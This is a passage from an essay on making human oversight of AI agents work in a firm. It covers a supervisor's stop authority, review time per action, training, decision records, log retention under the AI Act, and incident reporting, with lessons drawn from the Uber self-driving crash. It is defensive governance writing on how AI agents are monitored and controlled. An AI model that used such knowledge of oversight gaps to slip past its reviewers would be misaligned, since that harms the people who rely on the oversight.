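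The supervisor needs authority to stop the agent without asking anyone or suffering for it afterwards. Suppose the engineer finds a discrepancy at eight in the evening and the website is due to switch at nine. If only a director can postpone the switch and the director is on a plane, nobody is in control for that hour, even if someone's job description includes supervising the agent.

Review time is easy to promise and to check. An agent that takes 400 actions a day needs 3 hours and 20 minutes of review at 30 seconds an action. If the firm gives the engineer one hour, it has decided that she will review fewer than a third of them, and the owner should answer for that decision. She also needs training, since she can't correct an agent whose limits she doesn't know, but training is no substitute for the right conditions. Uber's driver was trained, and after the crash the company mostly made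 changes other than training. It put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time, and made the Volvo's own emergency braking available again.

Technical logs show what an agent did. Accountability also requires a record of what people decided, including who set the agent's permissions, what an approver saw, and which requests for more time or another reviewer a manager turned down. This record protects the engineer, because without it an investigator will find her name on the final approval and little trace of the decisions that made her mistake likely. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short when harm appears slowly, such as when a customer discovers a lost contract only at its yearly renewal.

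Incident reports are useful only if people are willing to write them. Uber encouraged its drivers to report their own violations and those of colleagues, but drivers could lose their jobs for using a phone at the wheel, and half of the 18 it caught did. Nobody had reported the driver in the crash. A firm can separate fact-finding from discipline, as the NTSB does, and ask for reports of near misses as well as harm. It also has to look for problems itself, because some people will stay silent and others won't know anything has happened. After reading a good report on the merged customers, the wife would know why she lost her contract, who decided how much checking was enough, and what the firm has changed since.
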